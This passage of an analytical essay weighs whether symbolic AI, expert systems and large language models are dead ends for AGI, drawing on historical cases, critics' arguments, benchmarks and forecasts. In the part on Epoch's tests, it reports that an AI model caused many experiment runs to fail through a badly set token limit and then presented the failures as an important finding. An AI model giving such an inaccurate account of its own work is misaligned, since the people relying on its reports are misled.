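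Yudkowsky also wrote that working without insight makes everything "difficult and tedious and annoying". Language models learn from trillions of words, far more than any child hears. A better theory might have led to something much more efficient, but nobody can check this until someone has one.

### What Yudkowsky has said since

By 2023 Yudkowsky expected neural networks, or something close to them, to lead to superhuman AI. In a TED talk that year, he described current systems as "giant, inscrutable matrices" that developers adjust until they work. His "wild guess" was that something smarter than humanity would arrive after "zero to two" more breakthroughs as large as the transformer. He no longer seemed to think developers had to understand how a system works to build it, though he thought their lack of understanding made the system very dangerous.

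He still thinks that people could understand intelligence. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, argues that in science, claims that something is beyond understanding have a very poor record, and that researchers have already made some progress on intelligence. This is compatible with what happened in deep learning, because engineers can build something without understanding it even if it is understandable in principle.

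Users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum have argued about how wrong the 2008 essays were. Critics say that Yudkowsky missed the most important development in his own field. They point out that he made fun of hopes for neural networks, described himself in a comment as "no fan of neurons", and named brain copying and simulated evolution as the only plans on his list that would eventually work. Some add that he now uses similar reasoning to make confident claims about the dangers of neural networks, so his record should lower people's trust in those claims.

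Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he was attacking bad arguments. A person can think a claim is true and also think most people believe it for poor reasons, and a network's slight resemblance to a brain is still a poor reason to expect intelligence from it. They also say his main objection to neural networks was about safety. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" he warned that someone who did not understand an AI system could not predict that it would do anything good. One defender, who made the same mistake, says Yudkowsky has admitted he was wrong about the timing, as almost everyone was.

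Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and expected human-level AI in the 2020s, was an exception. According to the same defender, Legg relied partly on the growth of computing power and partly on new discoveries about the brain, most of which have had little to do with the design of language models. If so, the growth of computing power was a better guide than resemblance to the brain, even in his case.

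The defenders are right about the logic of the essays, but Yudkowsky did expect what the critics say he expected. His warning that a design will fail unless its designer knows it will work is about whether AI succeeds, so a concern with safety can't explain it. Some critics have overstated their case, though. One wrote that Yudkowsky still favoured symbolic AI around 2016, then looked up the old conversations and warned readers that this recollection was unreliable.

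He rejected both neural networks and symbolic AI largely because of his own view of what intelligence requires. That view led him to underestimate neural networks, so it is weaker evidence against symbolic AI than it seemed in 2008. His more specific points about logic still stand, because they never depended on that view.

### Enough to pursue and enough to believe

Pursuing an approach requires less evidence than believing it will work, so a loose resemblance to the brain was a good enough reason for Rosenblatt to build perceptrons. The machines were fairly cheap, and he could learn something by testing them. Yudkowsky himself conceded that flapping wings were "worth trying once". A universality theorem adds little to the case for pursuing an approach. It shows only that one particular objection doesn't rule the approach out, which can also be true of many approaches that nobody should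 fund.

A measured trend can justify much larger sums, at least for the next step, without anyone having to believe that the last step will be AGI. A developer with ten times as much computing power can estimate the next model's loss before paying to train it, and can expect a model with a lower loss to be more capable. If the trend continues, the developer can make the same decision again with better information.

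To believe that, people need evidence that connects the part they have measured or understood to the full range of human intellectual work. A tested theory of what general intelligence requires could provide it, if supporters could also show that their method meets those requirements. A sufficiently exact copy of a brain could too, but nobody has either. A trend could also provide it, but it would have to track a wide range of abilities directly and predict new ones before they appeared, and there would have to be some reason to think it would continue far enough. The fall in loss meets only part of this standard, because it predicts how well a model will guess the next token much better than it predicts what the model will be able to do.

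"You don't understand why it works" was a fair complaint about neural networks in 2008, but they succeeded at a great deal anyway. Critics who doubt that a well-measured trend will continue should therefore also make a case, saying which abilities will stop improving, at roughly what point, and why.

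## A dead end as a general theory may be a useful tool

An approach can save a company millions of dollars a year by doing one job well and still never lead to general intelligence. Success at that job doesn't show that it could do every job. A general method isn't necessarily useful, either. A program that writes out every possible proof in a formal system, shortest first, will eventually prove everything provable in it. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw called this the British Museum algorithm. No way of finding proofs is more general, but the number of possible proofs grows so fast with their length that reaching an interesting one would take impractically long.

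### The first-step fallacy

People often describe a useful system as a first step towards general intelligence. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel questioned this early on, in reply to a paper by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy proposed a program with common sense that would deduce what to do from statements about its situation. In his example, a man at his desk needs to get to the airport. The program starts from facts such as "I am at my desk", "my desk is at home" and "my car is at home", and concludes that he should walk to the car and drive.

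Bar-Hillel found a mistake even in this simple example. McCarthy had assumed that if A is at B and B is at C, then A is at C. This is false if "at" means something like "right next to", because many short distances can add up to a long one. In the exchange, reprinted in *Foundations of scientific research* (2012), Bar-Hillel called the gap between McCarthy's general programme and the example enormous, and he was not persuaded that anyone had taken even the first step towards closing it.

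Hubert Dreyfus credits Bar-Hillel with identifying the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that an early success lies on a path that leads to the goal. A forum post, *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, describes the same mistake with the example of someone who climbs Mount Everest as the start of a trip to the moon. The climber covers about 9 of the 384,000 kilometres, but the rest of the trip requires a rocket, and the climb doesn't help to build one.

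Some first steps do lead to more general systems, however. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes people who described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as first steps. Deep Blue and Watson led to little that was more general. But OpenAI kept the basic design of GPT-3, and its later models write software and prove theorems. Whether or not that path ends at AGI, it went much further than the other two, and nobody could have known this from the label "first step".

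The Wright brothers' longest flight in 1903 covered about 260 metres, and sixteen years later two pilots flew nonstop across the Atlantic. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, use this kind of comparison against linguists who judge modern language models by the failures of much simpler statistical ones. Unlike the person on the hill, an engineer in 1903 could give a reason to expect further progress, since a better engine and more fuel would keep the same kind of wing in the air for longer.

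Pointing out the fallacy exposes a gap in the argument for an approach but doesn't refute the approach itself. Supporters who call a system a first step need to explain how the next steps would follow. A critic who says the approach is a dead end has to identify what stops it, such as a point beyond which the method can't improve. Even work that doesn't lead directly to the goal can help, because solving a neighbouring problem sometimes shows how to tackle the main one, a point also made in the forum post.

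### Three successful tools

In the early 1980s, many researchers hoped that expert systems, which apply rules taken from human experts, would lead to much more general machine intelligence. The best-known success was XCON, originally called R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital built its VAX computers to order from about 420 kinds of components, and customers often forgot parts or chose incompatible ones. XCON completed each order and worked out where each part should go. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott translates one of its rules into English: roughly, if the next part to install is a certain kind of terminal connector, it has no panel space yet, and a suitable box has enough free slots, check for panel space.

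Digital had tried and failed to automate this job with ordinary programs. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and people estimated that it saved the company $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. But a rule about panel space doesn't help diagnose a patient. Expert systems also tended to fail in unfamiliar situations because, as Mitchell explains, the experts relied on common sense they had never put into the rules. McDermott met a mild form of this problem when Digital's experts wrongly swore they had told him everything relevant to two parts of the job.

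Chess once seemed a promising route to general intelligence. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in 1997, using 480 chips designed for chess and a chess-specific formula that scored positions on about 8,000 features.

The method depended on features of chess that few other tasks share. The rules are exact, both players can see the whole board, and checkmate is unambiguous. Chess also has few legal moves, about 30 in a typical position. The board game Go has about 250, so looking four moves ahead means examining almost 5,000 times as many sequences. Nobody managed to write a good formula for scoring Go positions, either. Go programs reached the top level in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo combined search with neural networks trained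 to identify promising moves and judge who was ahead. Most everyday tasks are harder still for a search program, because they have no list of legal moves.

McCarthy wanted machines to use logic in every subject. Logic programs have instead become excellent at problems that somebody has already stated exactly. One kind, called a SAT solver, takes a formula whose variables are each true or false, and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used such a solver on an old question about whether whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. This is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

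There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour those numbers, a figure with more than 2,300 digits, so no computer could check them one at a time. But once the colours given to a few numbers force a forbidden triple, the solver can rule out every colouring that includes those choices. The calculation took about two days on 800 processors and produced a 200-terabyte proof.

The solver could do this because "red", "blue" and "a² + b² = c²" have exact meanings. A long deduction about getting to the airport can go wrong even if every step is valid, because ordinary words like "at" are inexact. Facts about ordinary life also keep changing. Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, note that logic-based systems usually cannot adapt to such changes automatically, so people have to keep revising the systems' contents.

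### Tests for generality

All three tools did well at jobs that their builders had chosen in advance. François Chollet, an AI researcher, suggests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that AI's successes had been narrow because only in a narrow setting could researchers define their goal precisely and measure progress. He also warns that developers can buy almost any level of skill at one task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. A high score on that task is therefore weak evidence of generality. It is more useful to look at what happens when people try to go beyond it:

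- **Cost of each new domain.** If an approach is becoming more general, each new kind of work should take less effort than the last.
- **Transfer without redesign.** The system should be able to do some tasks that its builders did not prepare it for.
- **Gains from more resources.** Adding more of what the approach uses, such as rules, data or computing power, should keep extending what the system can do.

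Suppose the first domain takes ten person-years to cover. If every later one takes the same, a thousand domains will take 10,000 person-years. If each takes 20% less than the one before, the total will never exceed 50. A large company could fund even 10,000 person-years, so constant effort per domain doesn't by itself rule out the approach. But the builders have to know all thousand domains beforehand, whereas a generally intelligent system also has to cope with work that nobody foresaw.

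A method can transfer to new problems, but only to a limited range of them. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single learning method. The researchers gave it only the rules and trained a separate network for each game. This was a clear advance on Deep Blue, which could play only chess, but the method still needed exact rules so that it could play millions of practice games.

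XCON is a good case for all three tests because Digital kept adding to it for years. It grew as follows:

| Date | Number of rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype that could handle simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for formal testing |
| June 1980 | 500 | After a complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all of Digital's US assembly plants |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Handled all VAX-11 models made in the US |
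| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changed every year |

XCON was easy to extend to a domain that was nearly the same. In October 1980 two engineers extended it from one VAX model to a second, which required much of the same knowledge. The PDP-11, an older line of Digital computers, was much harder to add because it had more than ten times as many components and less definite rules for combining them. McDermott thought that if he had started with the PDP-11, Digital would probably never have adopted the program.

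XCON's rules could not help salespeople choose components, so that job took a separate program, XSEL. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit describes how researchers at Carnegie Mellon designed XSEL and Digital then had to train more people to maintain it. Digital's staff could reuse their programming tools in such projects, but most of what carried over was their own skill.

Adding more rules had mixed results. In 1980 McDermott's team made XCON follow special instructions from customers by adding about 100 rules, with almost no change to the existing ones. But handling special cases had already taken twice as much knowledge as performing the basic task. In 1987 Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON still worked satisfactorily but was becoming harder and harder to change. If half of 6,200 rules change in a year, the staff have to revise about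 60 a week to keep up with Digital's products.

XCON therefore passed the tests only for closely related computers. That is good evidence that it was a narrow tool, because Digital had the money, the staff and a strong motive to extend it. The same tests would have been less informative about the neural networks of the time, because nobody could yet give them enough data and computing power.

### Logic as a component

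An approach that has failed as a general theory can be reused as part of a system built on different ideas. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, is an example. A mathematician writes definitions, statements and proofs in Lean, and a part of the software called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows by the rules of logic.

Lean was already general within mathematics, since the same kernel can check proofs about numbers, shapes or symmetries. The labour of writing proofs in enough detail held it back. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions that a community of experts took about eighteen months to formalize one result chosen by the mathematician Peter Scholze.

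AI agents built on language models have removed much of this labour. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Lean's kernel checked every logical step. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formal proof takes a different route for one of them, in the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

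Nine days later the company released a second formalization, this time of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes the formalization.

This success can seem to vindicate symbolic AI. The new systems have both the generator and the test that Newell and Simon thought a problem-solver needs. The kernel supplies the test by applying explicit rules to symbols. It also makes large teams of agents practical, because an agent can build on another's proof without having to trust it.

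But the hard part of symbolic AI was always generating good candidates out of an astronomical number of bad ones, not testing them, and in these systems neural networks generate the candidates. The networks can also do a great deal without the kernel, which cannot find a proof by itself. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, more than half of them without any Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, mentions only three retractions among them, all because of a sign error.

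The same post shows that the kernel also doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and its first case is that a³ + b³ never equals c³. Suppose someone writes it in Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The statement is now false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will reject any attempted proof, but someone who understands the theorem has to notice that the statement isn't the one intended. For the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions that fix the meaning of the statement run to about 5,600 lines.

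Lean's success shows that logic is a good standard for correct proofs, which few critics of symbolic AI disputed. It doesn't show that thinking is logical deduction, just as an accountant's use of a calculator doesn't show how accountants think. It is evidence against the claims that symbolic methods are useless and that AI would do better without them. A team of agents with a proof checker is the kind of mixed system that Minsky recommended.

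### Working without explaining

A system may also work very well and still not be a good theory of the ability it reproduces. Linguists have argued about this since language models became fluent. The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that children hear too little speech to work out the grammar of their language from that alone, so they must be born knowing part of it. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models refute this approach because they learn grammar from text without having any rules of grammar built in. He also proposed treating the models themselves as theories of language, better than those Chomsky's school had produced.

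The main argument for this is that the models predict well. *Looking forward* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that some models nearly match people's judgements about which sentences are grammatical. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) reports that some supporters conclude that if a model predicts language use better than any rival theory does, it is the better theory. They add that language may be like a financial market, whose behaviour comes from a huge number of interactions and not from a few simple principles. In that case, a good theory of language might be too complicated for anyone to grasp.

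Roni Katzir replied that language models do not properly distinguish ungrammatical sentences from merely improbable ones. People can tell that a sentence is grammatical even if nobody would ever say it. Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz objected that a scientific theory has to explain and not just predict. They also pointed out that models learn from far more data than children do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of twelve, and a model trained on 20 trillion tokens gets about 200,000 times as much. Its success is therefore weak evidence about how children learn language from so much less.

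Another objection concerns rules that no known human language has, such as marking a plural verb by putting a special word exactly four words after it. Linguists would like to know why no language has such rules. If a language model learned a language with these rules as easily as English, it could not explain their absence. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested whether this happens by training small models on English and on versions of English altered in ways like this. The models learned real English more easily, which weakens the objection, though experiments with more languages have given less consistent results.

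Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on that study, take a position between the two sides. They don't think language models replace linguistic theories, and they say linguists' work still offers the best descriptions of human grammar. But they think the models show how a system very different from the one linguists had assumed can learn grammatical structure.

One example is turning statements into questions. "The dog that is barking is hungry" becomes "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner who moved the first "is" to the front would get "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule depends on the sentence's structure, not its word order. In 2018 researchers found that some neural networks learned the wrong rule. In 2025 other researchers trained models on the same examples but with a more realistic training goal, and these models learned the right rule. So learning from strings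 of words does not inevitably produce the wrong rule.

This is useful evidence about what a learner needs, and linguists could not easily have got it from children, whose upbringing they can't control. It counts against the claim that nobody could learn such rules without a built-in grammar, but it does not show how children learn them. To show that, researchers would need to find out what the model has learned and how, and then check whether something similar happens in people. Piantadosi therefore had stronger support for challenging a claim of impossibility than for offering the models as a replacement theory.

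Kodner, Payne and Heinz compared language models to aeroplanes, which explain little about how birds fly. The comparison is fair, but aeroplanes still fly. Explaining so little is a serious fault in a model if the aim is to understand human language, but it matters much less if the aim is AGI, which is defined by the work a system can do. A critic who says that language models are a dead end for AGI has to name work they will not be able to do, not just show that they are poor theories of the human mind.

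## Whether large language models are a dead end

LeCun, Marcus, Chollet and the computer scientist Richard Sutton have all argued that large language models are a dead end for AGI. Their objections differ, so a new result can weaken one without affecting the others.

### What each critic rejects and proposes

LeCun rejects text prediction as a way to understand the physical world. According to IT之家, he said in Seoul that programming and mathematics suit language models because they involve predictable sequences, while most information about the world is much harder to predict. He has often said that a model that tries to predict every pixel of a video wastes effort on details such as the movement of leaves.

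His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary instead. One network, the encoder, turns a scene into a list of numbers that describes it. Another takes this description and a possible action, and predicts the description of the next scene. To choose an action, the system tests several this way and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. The main difficulty is that the encoder can give every scene the same description, which makes every prediction correct but useless, so the training has to force the descriptions to differ.

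The design works on a small scale. In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video, and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using the model picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere, succeeding roughly 65 to 80 percent of the time. LeCun has since left Meta to develop the idea at AMI Labs. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* described new preprints from his circle that gave the method theoretical support but showed current models are still brittle.

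LeCun also argues that a young child takes in more data through sight than a large language model gets from text. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. This comes to about 115 trillion bytes, roughly twice as much as 20 trillion tokens of text at 3 bytes each. He made the same comparison between a child and a chatbot in Paris in July, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. The argument is weak by itself, because most of those bytes are repetitive, and children born blind receive far fewer but still become intelligent.

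Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objects that language models do not learn from experience. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that such a model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen if it acts. In his view, the model has no goal in the world, so it cannot learn from events that it was wrong, and after training it stops learning from what happens to it.

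Sutton wants an agent that keeps learning from its own actions and their results. In his design, called OaK, the agent identifies useful features of its surroundings and makes bringing about each one a task. It learns a skill for each task and a model of what each skill leads to, and uses the model to plan. Sutton said in 2025 that this requires networks that can go on learning reliably, and that nobody had them. He had helped show why in a 2024 study led by Shibhansh Dohare. Ordinary deep networks that learned one task after another gradually lost the ability to learn, until they did no better than a shallow network. Resetting a few little-used units at regular intervals prevented this. This is useful progress on one component of OaK, but it is far from a working alternative to large language models.

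Marcus thinks that networks trained on examples do not reliably learn rules that hold in every case. *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) discusses a network with two billion parameters that still made arithmetic mistakes after training on 50 million examples. The product of 47,323 and 19,223 is always 909,690,029, and Marcus wrote that a close answer earns no credit. He argued that such models would not truly understand multiplication no matter how much data they received.

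The hybrids he favours would include an explicit model of things in the world and their states. Some hybrids have worked very well. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which combined a language model with a symbolic deduction program, solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. But a year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without a separate deduction program.

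Purely symbolic systems are much further behind. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested one on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a hidden rule from a few examples. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles and cost $0.000035 per puzzle. When they combined it with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. They don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

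Chollet created the ARC puzzles because he thought language models adapt poorly to anything new. In his view, they store a huge number of patterns and apply the ones that fit, but cannot devise a new method when none fits. In 2024 he called language models an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He proposes program synthesis, which searches for a short program that reproduces the given examples, with a neural network guiding the search. In 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to develop this approach.

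Methods of this general kind did well in the 2026 ARC contest. The winner scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) credits symbolic reasoning and systems that adapt during the test. But these entries solve one kind of puzzle, and by late 2026 none of the four critics had a system that could do the range of work that language models do.

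### The compounding-error argument

LeCun also has an argument that language models must fail at long tasks. He presented it in talks in 2023. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off the path to a correct one. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun argued that the chance of an answer being correct shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer, and that this could not be fixed without a major redesign. The same argument applies if we count steps instead of tokens. If each step has a 1% chance of error, the chance that 1,000 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

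The calculation is correct, but it assumes that errors can't be corrected. People make mistakes in long pieces of work and find many of them by rereading. A language model can also reread what it has written and correct its mistakes. If it corrects 99% of its errors, only one step in 10,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the chance of success rises to about 90%.

| Errors caught and repaired | Chance that 1,000 steps succeed |
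|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

Even with repair, the chance of success still falls exponentially as tasks get longer. A system that repairs 99% of its errors can work about a hundred times as long before its chance of success falls to the same level, but it will get through 100,000 steps only about 0.005% of the time. LeCun was therefore right that small errors matter more in longer tasks, but wrong that the design cannot cope with this.

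Measurements suggest that large language models' errors compound over longer tasks, but also that their error rate has kept falling. In 2025 the evaluation group METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the tasks to AI models. The length of task that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord found that the results fitted a simple model in which an AI has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task. Under this model, a system that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes only a quarter of two-hour tasks.

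LeCun's formula also treats errors as independent. In another 2025 study, Akshit Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when the context included their own earlier mistakes, which is worse than the formula assumes. The effect disappeared in models that reasoned before each answer.

Systems can also reduce errors by checking each step several times. Later that year, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. For each move, they made several separate calls to a model and accepted an answer once it led by enough votes. The puzzle suits this method unusually well, because every move has one correct answer and the researchers supplied the strategy.

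In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A model writing 50 tokens a second would produce about 16 million tokens in that time. If one token in a million caused an irreparable error, such a run would succeed less than once in a million attempts. Errors are easier to repair in mathematics, because a system can abandon a failed attempt and check a finished proof. It is still unknown whether models can repair their errors as well in work that has no such check.

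### Mathematics, new games and office work

The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how primes are distributed. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve high school contest problems in 2024.

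These results are hard to explain as repetition of existing text. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction. Patel quotes a narrower objection from Toby Ord, that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities.

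Models have improved on exams in other subjects too. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult questions from many academic fields. The best model scored 8% when Long Phan and colleagues introduced the test in January 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model could use tools, so part of the gain may come from looking things up. Even so, critics can no longer say that language models do poorly on expert questions.

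Most of these questions have a definite answer, and people in the field had discussed their subjects for years. Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of whether a system can adapt to something new. It puts the system into a small game without telling it the rules or the goal, so the system has to explore, work out how the game behaves and plan. People can solve every game in the test. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

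In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, the software that connects the model to the game, and 99.9% with another. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, while the other also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the harness. But that harness only helped the model remember its earlier reasoning, as a human player would, and gave it no knowledge of the games. On 96% of the levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested.

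According to Pixel Magazine, Chollet responded that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he moved his forecast for AGI earlier. This is the clearest change of mind among the four critics, but it does not mean he thinks Astra is AGI. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the test's small games cover very few of those skills.

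Large language models do worst at ordinary work. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard it uses for its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met this standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

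*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that models did better when the task was clearly defined, as in programming, than when it depended on judgment. In an earlier round of the study, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models.

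This is good evidence that current systems are not AGI, but weaker evidence that they are a dead end. The best average score was 65% in October and about 82% in November. Epoch had also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. The study covers one organisation, whose staff are specialists, so a capable person from another profession might also fail. But such a person could usually learn the job in a few months, and the tests do not show that a model could.

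Some people still think AGI has nearly arrived. When OpenAI launched Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" (Bauschard, 2026, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*). In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. But he only requires an AI to match most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, which leaves out most jobs, and he still finds areas where the model falls well short.

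### What the approach now includes

The critics first made their case against models that learned to predict text and answered immediately. Current systems also learn by reinforcement, reason at length, use tools, search through possible solutions and work in teams. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as the product of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. As with symbolic AI, each side can define the approach to suit its argument.

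It therefore helps to ask again whether the core idea gave a reason to expect each change to work, and which part produces the results. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, so the system has to succeed sometimes before it can improve. A network that chose at random among 100,000 tokens would have one chance in 10⁵⁰ of producing a particular ten-token answer, so it would practically never earn a reward. A network that has learned from human text already gets some answers right. Text prediction therefore provides the early successes that reinforcement learning needs, but it does not replace reinforcement learning, as the large gap in ability between GPT-4o and o1 showed.

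Neither text prediction nor reinforcement learning fully explains the successes of 2026. Those successes support the claim that language models, developed with reinforcement learning and tools, can do far more than their critics expected, but not that predicting more text would have been enough. Critics who dispute only that more text prediction would be enough are probably right, but the leading companies no longer rely on it alone.

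*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study by Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. The main advances were in filtering data and producing synthetic data, so even in text prediction, today's models do not simply learn from whatever people happened to write.

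Future changes could make the name even less informative. If developers give a language model a way to retain what it learns in use, and the system still relies on the model for most of its reasoning, it will be reasonable to call the result a development of the language-model approach. Sutton's approach will have succeeded instead if someone builds an agent that learns everything from its own experience and works as well without any training on text.

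### Surveys and forecasts

Critics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025 as part of a panel report on the future of AI research. The survey had 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics. Of those who answered the question about scaling, 76% said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

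The survey shows that doubt about scaling was common among AI researchers at the time, but not that three quarters of them thought language models were a dead end. "Unlikely" is weaker than "impossible", and a researcher can think scaling alone is not enough but expect it to work with a few additions. The respondents also chose to take part, so they may not represent the whole field, and they answered before most of the progress in reasoning and mathematics.

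Newer surveys are about dates instead of methods. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, who have excellent prediction records, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Both forecasts predate the results of that summer and autumn. In August, Anthropic found that 91% of its staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff know the technology well, but they also chose to work on it and have an interest in its success.

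In November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. Earlier that year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was one of his main reasons for the new forecast. He thinks AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does, because companies want methods that measurably work and do not need a theory of why. He also cites Anthropic's figures, according to which Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

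Patel still thinks language models lack basic learning abilities. He calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. In his words, it "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He expects researchers, most of them AIs, to discover what is missing. If he is right, people may reach AGI through language models even if those models are insufficient on their own.

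This argument is weakest in its step from mathematics to AI research. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's readers, objected that much of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into something a machine can measure. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The first measure doesn't capture much of what models gain from reinforcement learning. The second is better, but a system that learns new games quickly may still be bad at judging which experiment is worth doing, one of the things Epoch's models did badly.

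In the discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI systems would rapidly improve themselves beyond any human expert within about three years. He doubts that better software alone can produce such rapid improvement while computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. His median date for the automation of all work is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of rapid self-improvement above 50 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

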